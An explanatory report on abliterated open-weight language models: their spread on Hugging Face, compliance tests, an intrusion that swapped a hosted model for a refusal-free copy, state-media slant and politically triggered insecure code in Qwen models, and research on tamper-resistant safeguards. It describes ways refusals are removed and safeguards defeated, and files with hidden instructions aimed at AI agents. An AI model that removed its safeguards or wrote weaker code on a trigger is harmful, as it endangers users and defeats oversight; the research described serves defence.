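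Meta's Llama was the base for 4,386 of the repositories, about half. But Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of the copies that appeared before 1 March 2025 to 32.1% of later ones. Sokhansanj attributes this rise to three factors unrelated to political censorship: the spread of Chinese models generally, Qwen's strength in many languages, and Alibaba's good documentation for fine-tuning.

DeepSeek accounted for far fewer altered models, probably because of R1's size. The most common altered model had about 8 billion weights, a small fraction of R1's. DeepSeek's distilled models are smaller, but the study may have counted some altered copies of them under Qwen and Llama, the families they are built on.

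New copies tended to arrive in bursts. The study links these bursts to major releases and infers that people had established routines for altering each new model. That is plausible, but the study dates Qwen2's release to mid-2023, a year too early, so the bursts match the releases less closely than they appear to. Growth slowed in mid-2025, when fewer notable new models came out.

In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. By July the hub had more than 6,500 models with at least one of three labels, including "uncensored" and the name of a popular removal tool, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site Transformer. Neither 2026 total is comparable with 8,608, because each search used different terms. NPR's figures are the best evidence of growth, but some of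 the tenfold rise may only reflect the spread of the word "abliterated" after developers coined it in 2024. NPR didn't break its total down by base model, so the 2025 study remains the best guide to the Chinese share.

### How they behave

Labels such as "uncensored" are the makers' own descriptions, so Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones: two from Qwen, one distilled DeepSeek model, one Llama and one from the French company Mistral. Each model received 50 requests on subjects including fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. GPT-5 judged whether the model complied at least partly with each request.

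The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The September preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported 74.1% and 18.8%, using a weaker LLM judge. On 300 answers that the study's author labelled by hand, the preprint's judge matched the author's compliance labels 89.0% of the time, while GPT-5, the judge used for the later figures, matched them 99.7% of the time. The later figures are therefore more reliable.

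Model size had no consistent effect on compliance. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. The unaltered distilled DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, and excluding it lowers the average for unaltered models to about 14%. Its high rate fits Microsoft's finding that R1 itself was weak at refusing.

The study did not test each altered copy against its own original, so the gap between 80% and 19% partly reflects which models were in each group. The study also provides little evidence about political censorship. Altered DeepSeek models complied with 74% of requests on matters that Chinese rules restrict, but those requests included hacking and commercial fraud as well as political criticism, so the figure does not show how often the models complied with the political ones. Even the unaltered Chinese models often complied with requests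 in this set, although less often than the unaltered Western models.

### The Prime Intellect incident

In November 2026 an intruder unintentionally provided a much cleaner comparison. Prime Intellect rents out computing power and hosts open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the intruder replaced the model on one deployment with an abliterated copy that was already public. The copy answered that deployment's requests from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours.

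Prime Intellect published its account on 19 November, while the investigation was still under way. It had contacted every affected customer and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review the model's output from that period. The company couldn't easily do that review for them because it doesn't log requests. It found no sign that the intruder had recorded customers' prompts, taken credentials or altered any other model. It did not explain how the intruder got in or why they made the swap.

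Prime Intellect then tested the copy on three public sets of harmful requests.

| Test | What it contains | Original refused | Altered copy refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Requests covering ten kinds of misuse | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | Requests specific enough to distinguish a useful answer from a vague one | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | Requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological threats | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

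In total, refusals fell from 600 of 653 requests to three. Scores on two tests of ability, GPQA Diamond and τ-bench, did not change. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. τ-bench simulates customer-service conversations in which a model has to use software tools and follow a company's rules.

This is strong evidence that the refusals were in the weights, because the intruder changed nothing else in the system, not even the settings or the template that formats each conversation. Earlier comparisons of R1 on different hosts could not rule out a filter or a hidden instruction as the cause. The result also suggests that a customer who monitored only the quality of ordinary work would have noticed nothing for two days.

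This result is weaker evidence about how dangerous the copy was, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. StrongREJECT includes scoring designed to catch such answers, but Prime Intellect reported only refusals. It also didn't explain how it identified a refusal, so it may have missed evasive answers. Microsoft's HarmBench test of R1 used 320 requests. Prime Intellect's 240 may be the same set without the copyright requests, but the company doesn't specify.

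Prime Intellect also describes the copy's ability only as "unaffected" and gives no scores. Neither test would have detected a loss like R1 1776's eight-point drop on mathematics problems in Chinese. The company didn't report asking the copy about Tiananmen or Taiwan, topics on which it might repeat the official position, as Lin's altered Qwen2 did.

The intruder also presumably picked a copy that worked from those available, so it may not represent a typical download. It shows only that somebody could remove nearly all of this model's refusals with little apparent damage to the model.

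### Copies that still refuse or lose ability

A typical download probably does worse. The 20 altered models in Sokhansanj's test failed to comply with a fifth of the requests. They refused or deflected about 17% and answered about 3% with nonsense or errors. They complied least often with requests for biased or stereotyping content, possibly because the people who fine-tune such models have little interest in it.

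Makers' figures can understate these refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a practitioner's unreviewed report, in which a phrase search found three to five refusals per hundred prompts and an LLM judge found more than 33. In Young's larger test, the two methods agreed on average but differed by about seven points for individual models. A maker's figure for a particular copy could therefore be much too high or too low.

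Young mainly asked whether newer models resist the edit better than older ones. The study compared five pairs of older and newer releases, including two Qwen pairs, and edited every model with several methods under the same limits. An automatic judge counted refusals of 972 harmful requests. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer release retained between 26 percentage points less refusal and 37 points more than its predecessor. One edited Gemma model refused more often than the original.

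There was therefore no general trend towards models that resist the removal of refusals, though some edits clearly fail. Some of the differences between generations were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same edit, and one reversed when Young looked only at public test prompts. Young also measured how many refusals remained after a fixed number of attempts, but someone with more time could keep trying and publish only the best result. That would explain why Young's edits often left refusals while the copy in the Prime Intellect incident had almost none.

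Modified copies also vary in how much ability they lose. Arditi and colleagues found little loss in 2024, as did Lin. But Young reports that other comparisons found large differences in ability between copies made with different tools, and that the quick check the tools use to limit damage did not reliably prevent losses.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that school mathematics is a particularly sensitive test because each step of a calculation depends on the ones before it, so a small early disturbance can ruin the final answer. The answer to a multiple-choice question about a fact may survive the same disturbance. Sokhansanj concludes that altered models perform comparably on harmless tasks, but the study ran no ability tests and supports this only with the low rate of nonsense and errors.

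Removing refusals also doesn't add skill. Young describes an experiment in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, altered programming models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but their success rate depended on model size. A small abliterated model will therefore attempt nearly anything but do much of it badly, and the edit matters more as the original models improve.

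Ordinary benchmarks can also miss changes that matter in use. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Qwen3 and a Gemma 4 model with abliterated copies by the same maker. The models read briefings about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each of the four models made five predictions per share per week, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between an original and its copy was a side effect of abliteration.

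The altered Qwen predicted a rise 7.4 percentage points more often than its original, and the altered Gemma did so 12.2 points more often. Both used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.11 for Qwen and fell by less than 0.01 for Gemma. None of the four models had any skill at predicting shares, so the extra optimism did not improve the predictions.

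The copies otherwise followed instructions about as well as before. Qwen's scores for this were identical, and the only clear decline was that Gemma's copy less often named a concrete event that would change its mind. An independent researcher tested one copy of each model on one task, and nobody knows whether the shift towards optimism would appear in medical or legal questions. But the test is good evidence that an edit can change a model's judgement without reducing its ordinary competence.

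Fafuła also had to discard a first set of results for the altered Gemma. The copy's maker had packaged it with an outdated template, which garbled the instructions before the model received them. A user who downloaded that copy might have blamed abliteration for the packaging fault. Some reports of damaged copies may have the same cause. The Prime Intellect test avoided this problem because it used the original template.

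The evidence suggests that the edit's results vary. A well-made copy of a strong model can lose nearly all its refusals and keep its scores on standard tests. A hasty copy may still refuse a third of harmful requests or get worse at arithmetic. Users can't reliably tell from the download page which kind they have.

### Who uses them

Most altered models run on users' own computers and send no record to their developers, so nobody has good figures on how much people use them. Sokhansanj found just one uncensored model among the 529 on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2025, although startups such as Abliteration have since begun to sell access to such models.

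Security specialists have the most concrete case for models with fewer refusals. Finding a program's weaknesses and defending it can require the same knowledge as attacking it, and a model can't easily tell who is asking. When Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help, so the company used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). There is no indication that this was an altered copy, but the need was the same. Counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter told NPR that police might use altered models to simulate possible attacks.

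Fiction is another likely use, since safety training can make a model refuse to write violent or sexual scenes. The evidence is thin, but Sokhansanj evidently expected role-play models to be common enough to search for. NPR found people on X who said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. Researchers, including Fafuła, also use the copies to learn what refusal training does to a model. According to 何, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular removal tool, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, though he has no obvious way of knowing this.

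Abuse is just as hard to count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes growing malicious use and says the biggest obstacle to studying it is the difficulty of finding these models in the wild. NPR reported individual cases. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a person who wanted help with scam calls. In a pro-ISIS chat room, a person claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. Hunter was more worried that some altered models responded to plans for violence with cheerful encouragement, which he thought could push an isolated person further.

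Criminals don't always need an altered copy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests by Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Zhipu. When the original model's safeguards are this weak, abliteration mostly saves an attacker some effort. It makes a bigger difference for a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which refused over 90% of Prime Intellect's requests when asked plainly.

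Weidmann compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals will use along with everyone else. He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, and told NPR that restricting such models would leave them in the hands of the powerful. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, replies that the benefits don't outweigh the risks and that nobody can control a model after its release. Andy Arditi, who led the 2024 work on the refusal direction, wants a compromise that lets people customise a model without removing nearly every safeguard.

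### What hubs and licences allow

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to damage computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to 何. Thousands of models openly labelled as abliterated have stayed on the site, so in practice Hugging Face doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself. It seems to decide which models to remove based on their stated purpose. In early October 2026 it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but left up other models that the same maker advertised as unrestricted or abliterated.

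A maker can get around this by uploading the same weights with a blander description. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to apply, because the hub would have to test thousands of models, choose an acceptable rate of refusal, and decide what to do about originals that hardly refuse anything. Such a rule would also catch models like R1 1776 if the test counted political refusals.

Twenty accounts supplied most of the downloads of altered models in 2025, so a hub could restrict much of the traffic by acting against a few people, though they could then move elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR that he is already working to keep his tool available if hubs start removing abliterated models. American lawmakers watched a demonstration of such models in April 2026, but hubs in the United States still set most of their own rules. According to Sokhansanj, the government regulates access to uncensored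 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub.

Licences give developers little help against modified copies. DeepSeek released its V4 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change, share and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice, so an abliterated copy that keeps the notice complies. Some developers set stricter terms, as Meta did for Llama 2. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

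Stricter terms give a developer grounds to complain, but the developer may struggle to find the person responsible because many accounts that publish altered models are anonymous or only partly traceable. Some developers require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading, but a copy in someone else's repository may not require either.

Enforcement is easier when a file is designed to harm the person who downloads it. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found malicious model files in five Hugging Face repositories, several of them posing as uncensored copies of Qwen models, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still available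 that day on another site, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

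## 2026: what stays in a model after its refusals are removed

A model that no longer refuses still answers from what it has learned. In 2024, Lin's altered Qwen2 stopped refusing to discuss the Xinjiang camps but called them a lie. Removing that slant means changing the content of the answers, and neither this nor removing refusals can supply facts the model never learned. Research published in 2026 traced some of the slant to pretraining text, which models are trained on before any developer teaches them to refuse, and found signs of it in American models too.

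### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues published that research in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They studied news that the Chinese state writes or selects, using 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same text in the nearly 190 million web documents that make up the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset.

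The researchers looked for copies by comparing the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and calculating a cosine from the counts. The threshold for a match was 0.2, the cosine of two documents that have 100 different sequences each and share 20 of them. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and was close to the average among documents about football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on the other 88%.

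Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the same text in finished models. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state media and gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their political answers.

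To test that, the researchers took a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, which had seen relatively little Chinese. In separate runs, they continued its pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages that contained neither. Each run ended with ordinary post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

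The original model, for example, described China as an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it denied this and called China a democratic country, while training on 64,000 random web pages did not change its answer. The slant remained after the English post-training and also appeared in other languages, especially those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

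The experiment may exaggerate what happens in a commercial model. Llama 2 had seen little other Chinese text, and the news articles came at the end of its pretraining, when they may have had more influence than if they had been mixed in throughout. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they accept that they can't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

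They therefore also tested commercial models. A model tends to draw on text in the language of the question, so if state media has influenced it, its answers about China should be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and English, unlabelled and translated into the same language. They picked the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on subjects unrelated to China. When an LLM judged the answers, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, higher than for smaller models from the same companies. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Party gave similar results.

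The same pattern appeared across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government than answers in English.

A gap between languages can have other causes. People writing in Chinese may describe China more positively even when they aren't repeating the state's wording, and a model may adapt its answer to the reader it expects. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested more than 20 models for the evaluation company Vals AI and found some support for the second explanation. Some models answered more favourably to China when their instructions placed them at a company in mainland China rather than one in the United States. The Llama experiment is the best evidence that state media contributes to the gap, because the researchers controlled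 the text.

Most of the models Ozerov tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, but the gap was much larger in Chinese models. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), which used 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues, also found that both the language and the developer's country affect a model's answers. Language had the larger effect on issues related to China, particularly sovereignty and human rights.

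A comparison between languages can't measure how slanted a model is overall. *Model Audit*, a web page on which Waight and colleagues repeated their test with newer models, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 0.59 on questions about China, where 0.5 means no difference between Chinese and English. But a model that repeated the official line in both languages would score 0.5. The new test also excludes questions that a model refused in either language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions.

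Censorship also affects training data by removing text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses "censorship bias" to mean the effect of training on the text that remains after deletions, alterations and self-censorship. A model trained on such text may be less likely to express prohibited views because they seldom appear in its training data. A search for copies of state articles can't detect this effect, so the 1.64% covers only part of the state's influence.

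### Why deleting the refusal leaves the slant

The toy example of the refusal direction can be extended to show the difference. Suppose a third number in the model's activity represents how favourably it is about to describe the Chinese government, and that refusal doesn't depend on this number. The refusal direction is then r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a question about the Party produces the activity (4, 7, 3), its projection onto r is still 8, and deleting the direction gives

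$$(4, 7, 3) - 8 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (-0.8, 0.6, 3).$$

The signal to refuse is gone, but the 3 is unchanged, so the model now gives the favourable answer it would have withheld. In a real model, the two directions might overlap a little, and deleting one would then also shift the other.

This is an inference from how the edit works, since Waight and colleagues didn't test abliterated models. It fits Lin's result with Qwen2 and the *Nature* study's finding that commercial models showed the slant in answers they were already willing to give.

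Fine-tuning can change the content of answers, but training a model for another purpose may leave their political content unchanged. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. This is compatible with abliteration's effect on refusals, since a small edit aimed at refusals can remove them even if a political slant can persist through much more training aimed at something else.

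Targeting a slant directly may still remove part of it. The crosscoder study found "Chinese government alignment" patterns, which suggest that some of the slant is compact enough to edit.

### The October 2026 measurements on Qwen

In October 2026, Interpretic AI and Hirundo reported doing something like this. Both companies publish modified copies of Alibaba's Qwen models, and each measured its own work. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, describes both sets of results. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, gives Hirundo's account and adds figures for a third model.

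| Company and model | Questions | Original: censored or slanted | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic, Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions, in Chinese | 98 (86.7%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 questions, written by Hirundo | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6-35B | The same 500 questions | 89.8% | 2.8% |

Interpretic took its questions from Pan and Xu's set of 145 rather than writing its own. An LLM judged which answers were censored, but Interpretic doesn't name the LLM or say whether a person checked any of its decisions. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code.

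Hirundo counts bias and propaganda as well as censorship, so its figures also cover state-aligned answers. Its method, "behavioral unlearning", is extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. If the figures are roughly right, targeted training can remove much of the slant on the questions tested, much more than abliteration did for Qwen2. But Hirundo wrote the test and sells the method, so its result has the same weakness as Perplexity's perfect score for R1 1776.

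Neither company's figures show that the new answers are true, and Interpretic itself warns that a substantive answer may be wrong. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". If that were literally true, an edited copy could only invent an answer, as Frank's edited Qwen3-8B often did. Testing the modified copies would require checking their answers against the historical record.

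Tests in a single language may also miss some of what remains. SpeechMap, a public research project cited in the anoni.net article, tested the earlier Qwen3 models in May 2025 and found the censorship most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish. Interpretic's test in Chinese was therefore probably the most demanding, but Interpretic didn't report how the copy answers political questions in other languages.

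Ozerov's test is more independent, because Vals AI evaluates other companies' models. Some Qwen derivatives leaned less towards China and endorsed official positions less often than the originals, but the original lean could still "creep out". Most of the recent Chinese models in the test rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead, with DeepSeek's latest model as the main exception. But they didn't always endorse it. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

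Ozerov's score counts an answer as pro-China if it repeats official narratives, takes the government's side on a question of values, or describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. A derivative can therefore lower its score by becoming more accurate or by adopting Western views, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean its answers are more truthful. Hirundo calls its treatment "Westernization", a franker description than Perplexity's "unbiased".

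Some of the remaining slant may also appear on subjects that such tests don't cover. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) asked a Qwen model about China's international reputation, which few people outside China would consider a sensitive subject. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a line about recalling what fine-tuning had taught it about China, and the model continued with a list of guidelines for its answer. The added line implied that such guidelines existed, so the model may have invented some of them. Ozerov found that in some ordinary tasks, models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

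By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either company's measurements and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

### Qwen's restrictions in other companies' products

At the end of November, Hirundo published *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), a study of "decision models" that other companies had built from Qwen. These small models make quick decisions, such as whether an AI system should allow a request. They don't write political answers, so an ordinary censorship test wouldn't apply. Hirundo instead used 496 matched pairs of requests, with one request in each pair about China and the other about somewhere else.

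On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserves restriction, Perplexity's model rated the requests about China 16 points higher, and Cloudflare's rated them 15.8 points higher. The difference was 5.1 points for Google's decision model and almost zero for OpenAI's. Perplexity had retrained R1 in 2025 to remove Chinese censorship, but by late 2026 it was distributing a model that had apparently inherited some censorship from Alibaba.

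Leybovich attributes the difference to Qwen rather than to the data the other companies used. Hirundo's patch changes only the Qwen part of each model, and it reduced the gap by 46% to 82% in the 17 models the company patched, which supports that explanation. At those rates, a 16-point gap would shrink to about 3 to 9 points. The patched models still blocked harmful requests, and their accuracy on a public benchmark changed by at most one point. By the measurements of Hirundo, which sells the patch, even an edit aimed directly at the political restrictions left some of them in place.

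### Does political context make code less secure?

A more serious claim is that the political training affects work with no political content. The first prominent evidence was *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which the American security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without a political trigger, and 27.2% of the time when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, slightly less than the 50% in VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. The Tibet request also mentions an industrial control system, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of "Tibet".

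CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a web application for a Uyghur community centre. The application stored passwords properly and had an administrator's page, but it never checked who was logging in, so the whole system was open to the public. The flaw disappeared when the researchers sent the same request with a neutral context. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code connected with Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, even though its reasoning contained a plan for a valid answer. The missing login check would be much harder for a customer to notice than these refusals, which are a familiar form of political censorship.

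In May 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In different trials, the user appeared to work for a US defence contractor, a Chinese organisation or a Russian defence contractor, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government. Luria gives the largest increase as 130%, for Qwen3-Coder. The comparison is limited, though, because it includes only one American model, and Booz Allen does much of its business with the US government. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* also warns that a model's code varies so much between runs that one attempt per prompt reveals little, which is a reason for caution about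 single examples like the Uyghur centre's website.

Hirundo then ran a narrower but stricter experiment on Qwen3-Coder. It repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, where users register, log in and store private text, changing only the phrase that named the client. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral clients. Another 210 requests included an instruction to write secure code. Hirundo ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, counting a flaw only if an attack succeeded.

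| Clients compared | Flaw counted | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | At least one attack succeeded | 70% | 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral clients | Any user could read everyone's private text | Nearly half | About a third |
| US contractor and neutral clients, with the security instruction | At least one attack succeeded | 74% | 59% |

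Headlines such as *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) drew on the gap in the first row. Hirundo describes that gap as a 19% higher chance of a hackable app, which is a difference of 11 percentage points. The company reports that all three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But if the first row's percentages cover all 190 apps for each client, the 95% margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points.

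The choice of task matters more. Hirundo tried 11 tasks in small samples, then ran the full experiment on the one with the clearest gap. Repeating that task many times can establish that its gap is real, but a task chosen this way probably has an unusually large gap. Hirundo also deliberately chose extreme clients, and the three rows use different pairs of clients and two kinds of flaw. A company that uses Qwen3-Coder for other tasks, without naming a politically sensitive client, can't infer much about its own risk from these numbers.

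Luria compares the behaviour to a "sleeper agent", a model that acts normally until something triggers it. According to the appendix to the same post, however, the experiment can't show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Training a model to treat certain groups as unwelcome may unintentionally affect its other work for them. The effect may also come from the type of client rather than its politics. For example, a request from a defence contractor may lead the model to write a different or more complicated app, with more places for errors. Comparing American and Chinese contractors partly controls for this, but the Hong Kong group had no equivalent, such as a democracy group that Beijing doesn't object to. The model also wrote poor code for everyone, and about a third of the neutral clients' apps leaked private text.

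Hirundo's modified copy provides a test of the political explanation. If the same training produces both the slanted answers and the weaker code, removing the slant should also close the gaps. The copy's score on the 500 political questions fell to 4.0%, and none of the three gaps was still statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the copy produced working apps and exploitable apps at about the same rates as the original. Luria concludes that the weakness was in the weights and that removing the model's political alignment fixed it.

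The first conclusion is reasonable, because Hirundo ran the model itself and compared two sets of weights on identical requests. The second is less secure, because a gap can stop being statistically significant without disappearing, especially if it was only just outside the margin of error to begin with. Hirundo also reports in its appendix that the modified copy still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and neutral clients, which the company interprets as an effect of the type of organisation rather than the country. The same effect could explain at least part of the original result. Hirundo compared only the original model and its modified copy. A third copy, given the same amount of training on something unrelated to politics, would help to show whether the gaps closed because the slant was gone or because further training had disturbed them.

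## 2024 to 2026: attempts to build safeguards that survive modification

Since 2024, several research groups have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove than ordinary refusal training. No safeguard can be permanent, because someone with enough money could train a model without it from scratch. The practical aim is a "tamper-resistant" safeguard, one that would cost more to remove than an attacker would pay.

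Researchers measure tamper resistance by fine-tuning a protected model on the kind of material it should refuse or not know, and counting the training steps before the unwanted behaviour returns. Each step processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once. Some studies also report the amount of text or the cost. Abliteration involves no training steps, so tests of defences against it measure how often the edited model still refuses and how much ability it has lost.

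These figures apply only to the attacks tested. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem to rating a household safe. One common rating means the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. An attacker with a model's weights has many tools. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several, including fine-tuning, steering, quantisation and merging with other models, and concludes that current safeguards typically fail across this range of methods.

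### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR. They first suppressed a dangerous subject in the knowledge of a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion weights, then ran a training loop 750 times. Each time, the program fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, checked how much of the knowledge came back, and adjusted the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would recover less. A second training goal kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it had been.

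The protected model was tested with WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its questions cover expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% in biology and the protected one 28.1%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them variations on the same procedure and usually 500 steps long, the protected model averaged 35.2%. Models protected by older methods went back above 60%.

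TAR's protection lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals of harmful requests than at preserving restrictions on knowledge. After fine-tuning, hostile prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model.

A version of the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues then tested TAR again with the released model and original code. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. The results varied widely, and the best attempt at each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. An attacker needs only one success, so an average over many attacks is a poor measure of safety. RepNoise, another defence from 2024, failed in much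 the same way.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether TAR had removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. They trained the model on text that didn't contain the knowledge, which could not have brought it back if it were gone. This training restored much of the biology score, so TAR had evidently only suppressed the knowledge.

Broader tests were no more encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five Llama models with added defences. It counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1 for compliance and quality. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and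 in a smaller experiment Qwen3-32B reached 0.88.

The released TAR model reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it answered only about 18% of general questions correctly before an attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it helped one Llama model slightly and did not help Qwen3-8B.

Another defence, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack but failed against a full-strength one. Defences like this may still be useful when a customer accidentally weakens a model's refusals. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for suppressing knowledge withstand at most several hundred steps of deliberate fine-tuning in outside tests.

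### Spreading refusal more widely

Abliteration works because a model's tendency to refuse depends mostly on one direction in its activity. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this is because refusals are so short and uniform. They trained three small models to give longer refusals. When asked how to forge the sender of an email for a scam, a model would explain in neutral terms what email forgery is, decline to help, and then say why it would be wrong.

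The training set had 4,289 harmful prompts with long refusals written by GPT-4o, plus 5,711 ordinary instructions included to preserve the models' usefulness. The table gives percentages before and after abliteration.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary model | Refusals, long-refusal model | General knowledge, long-refusal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
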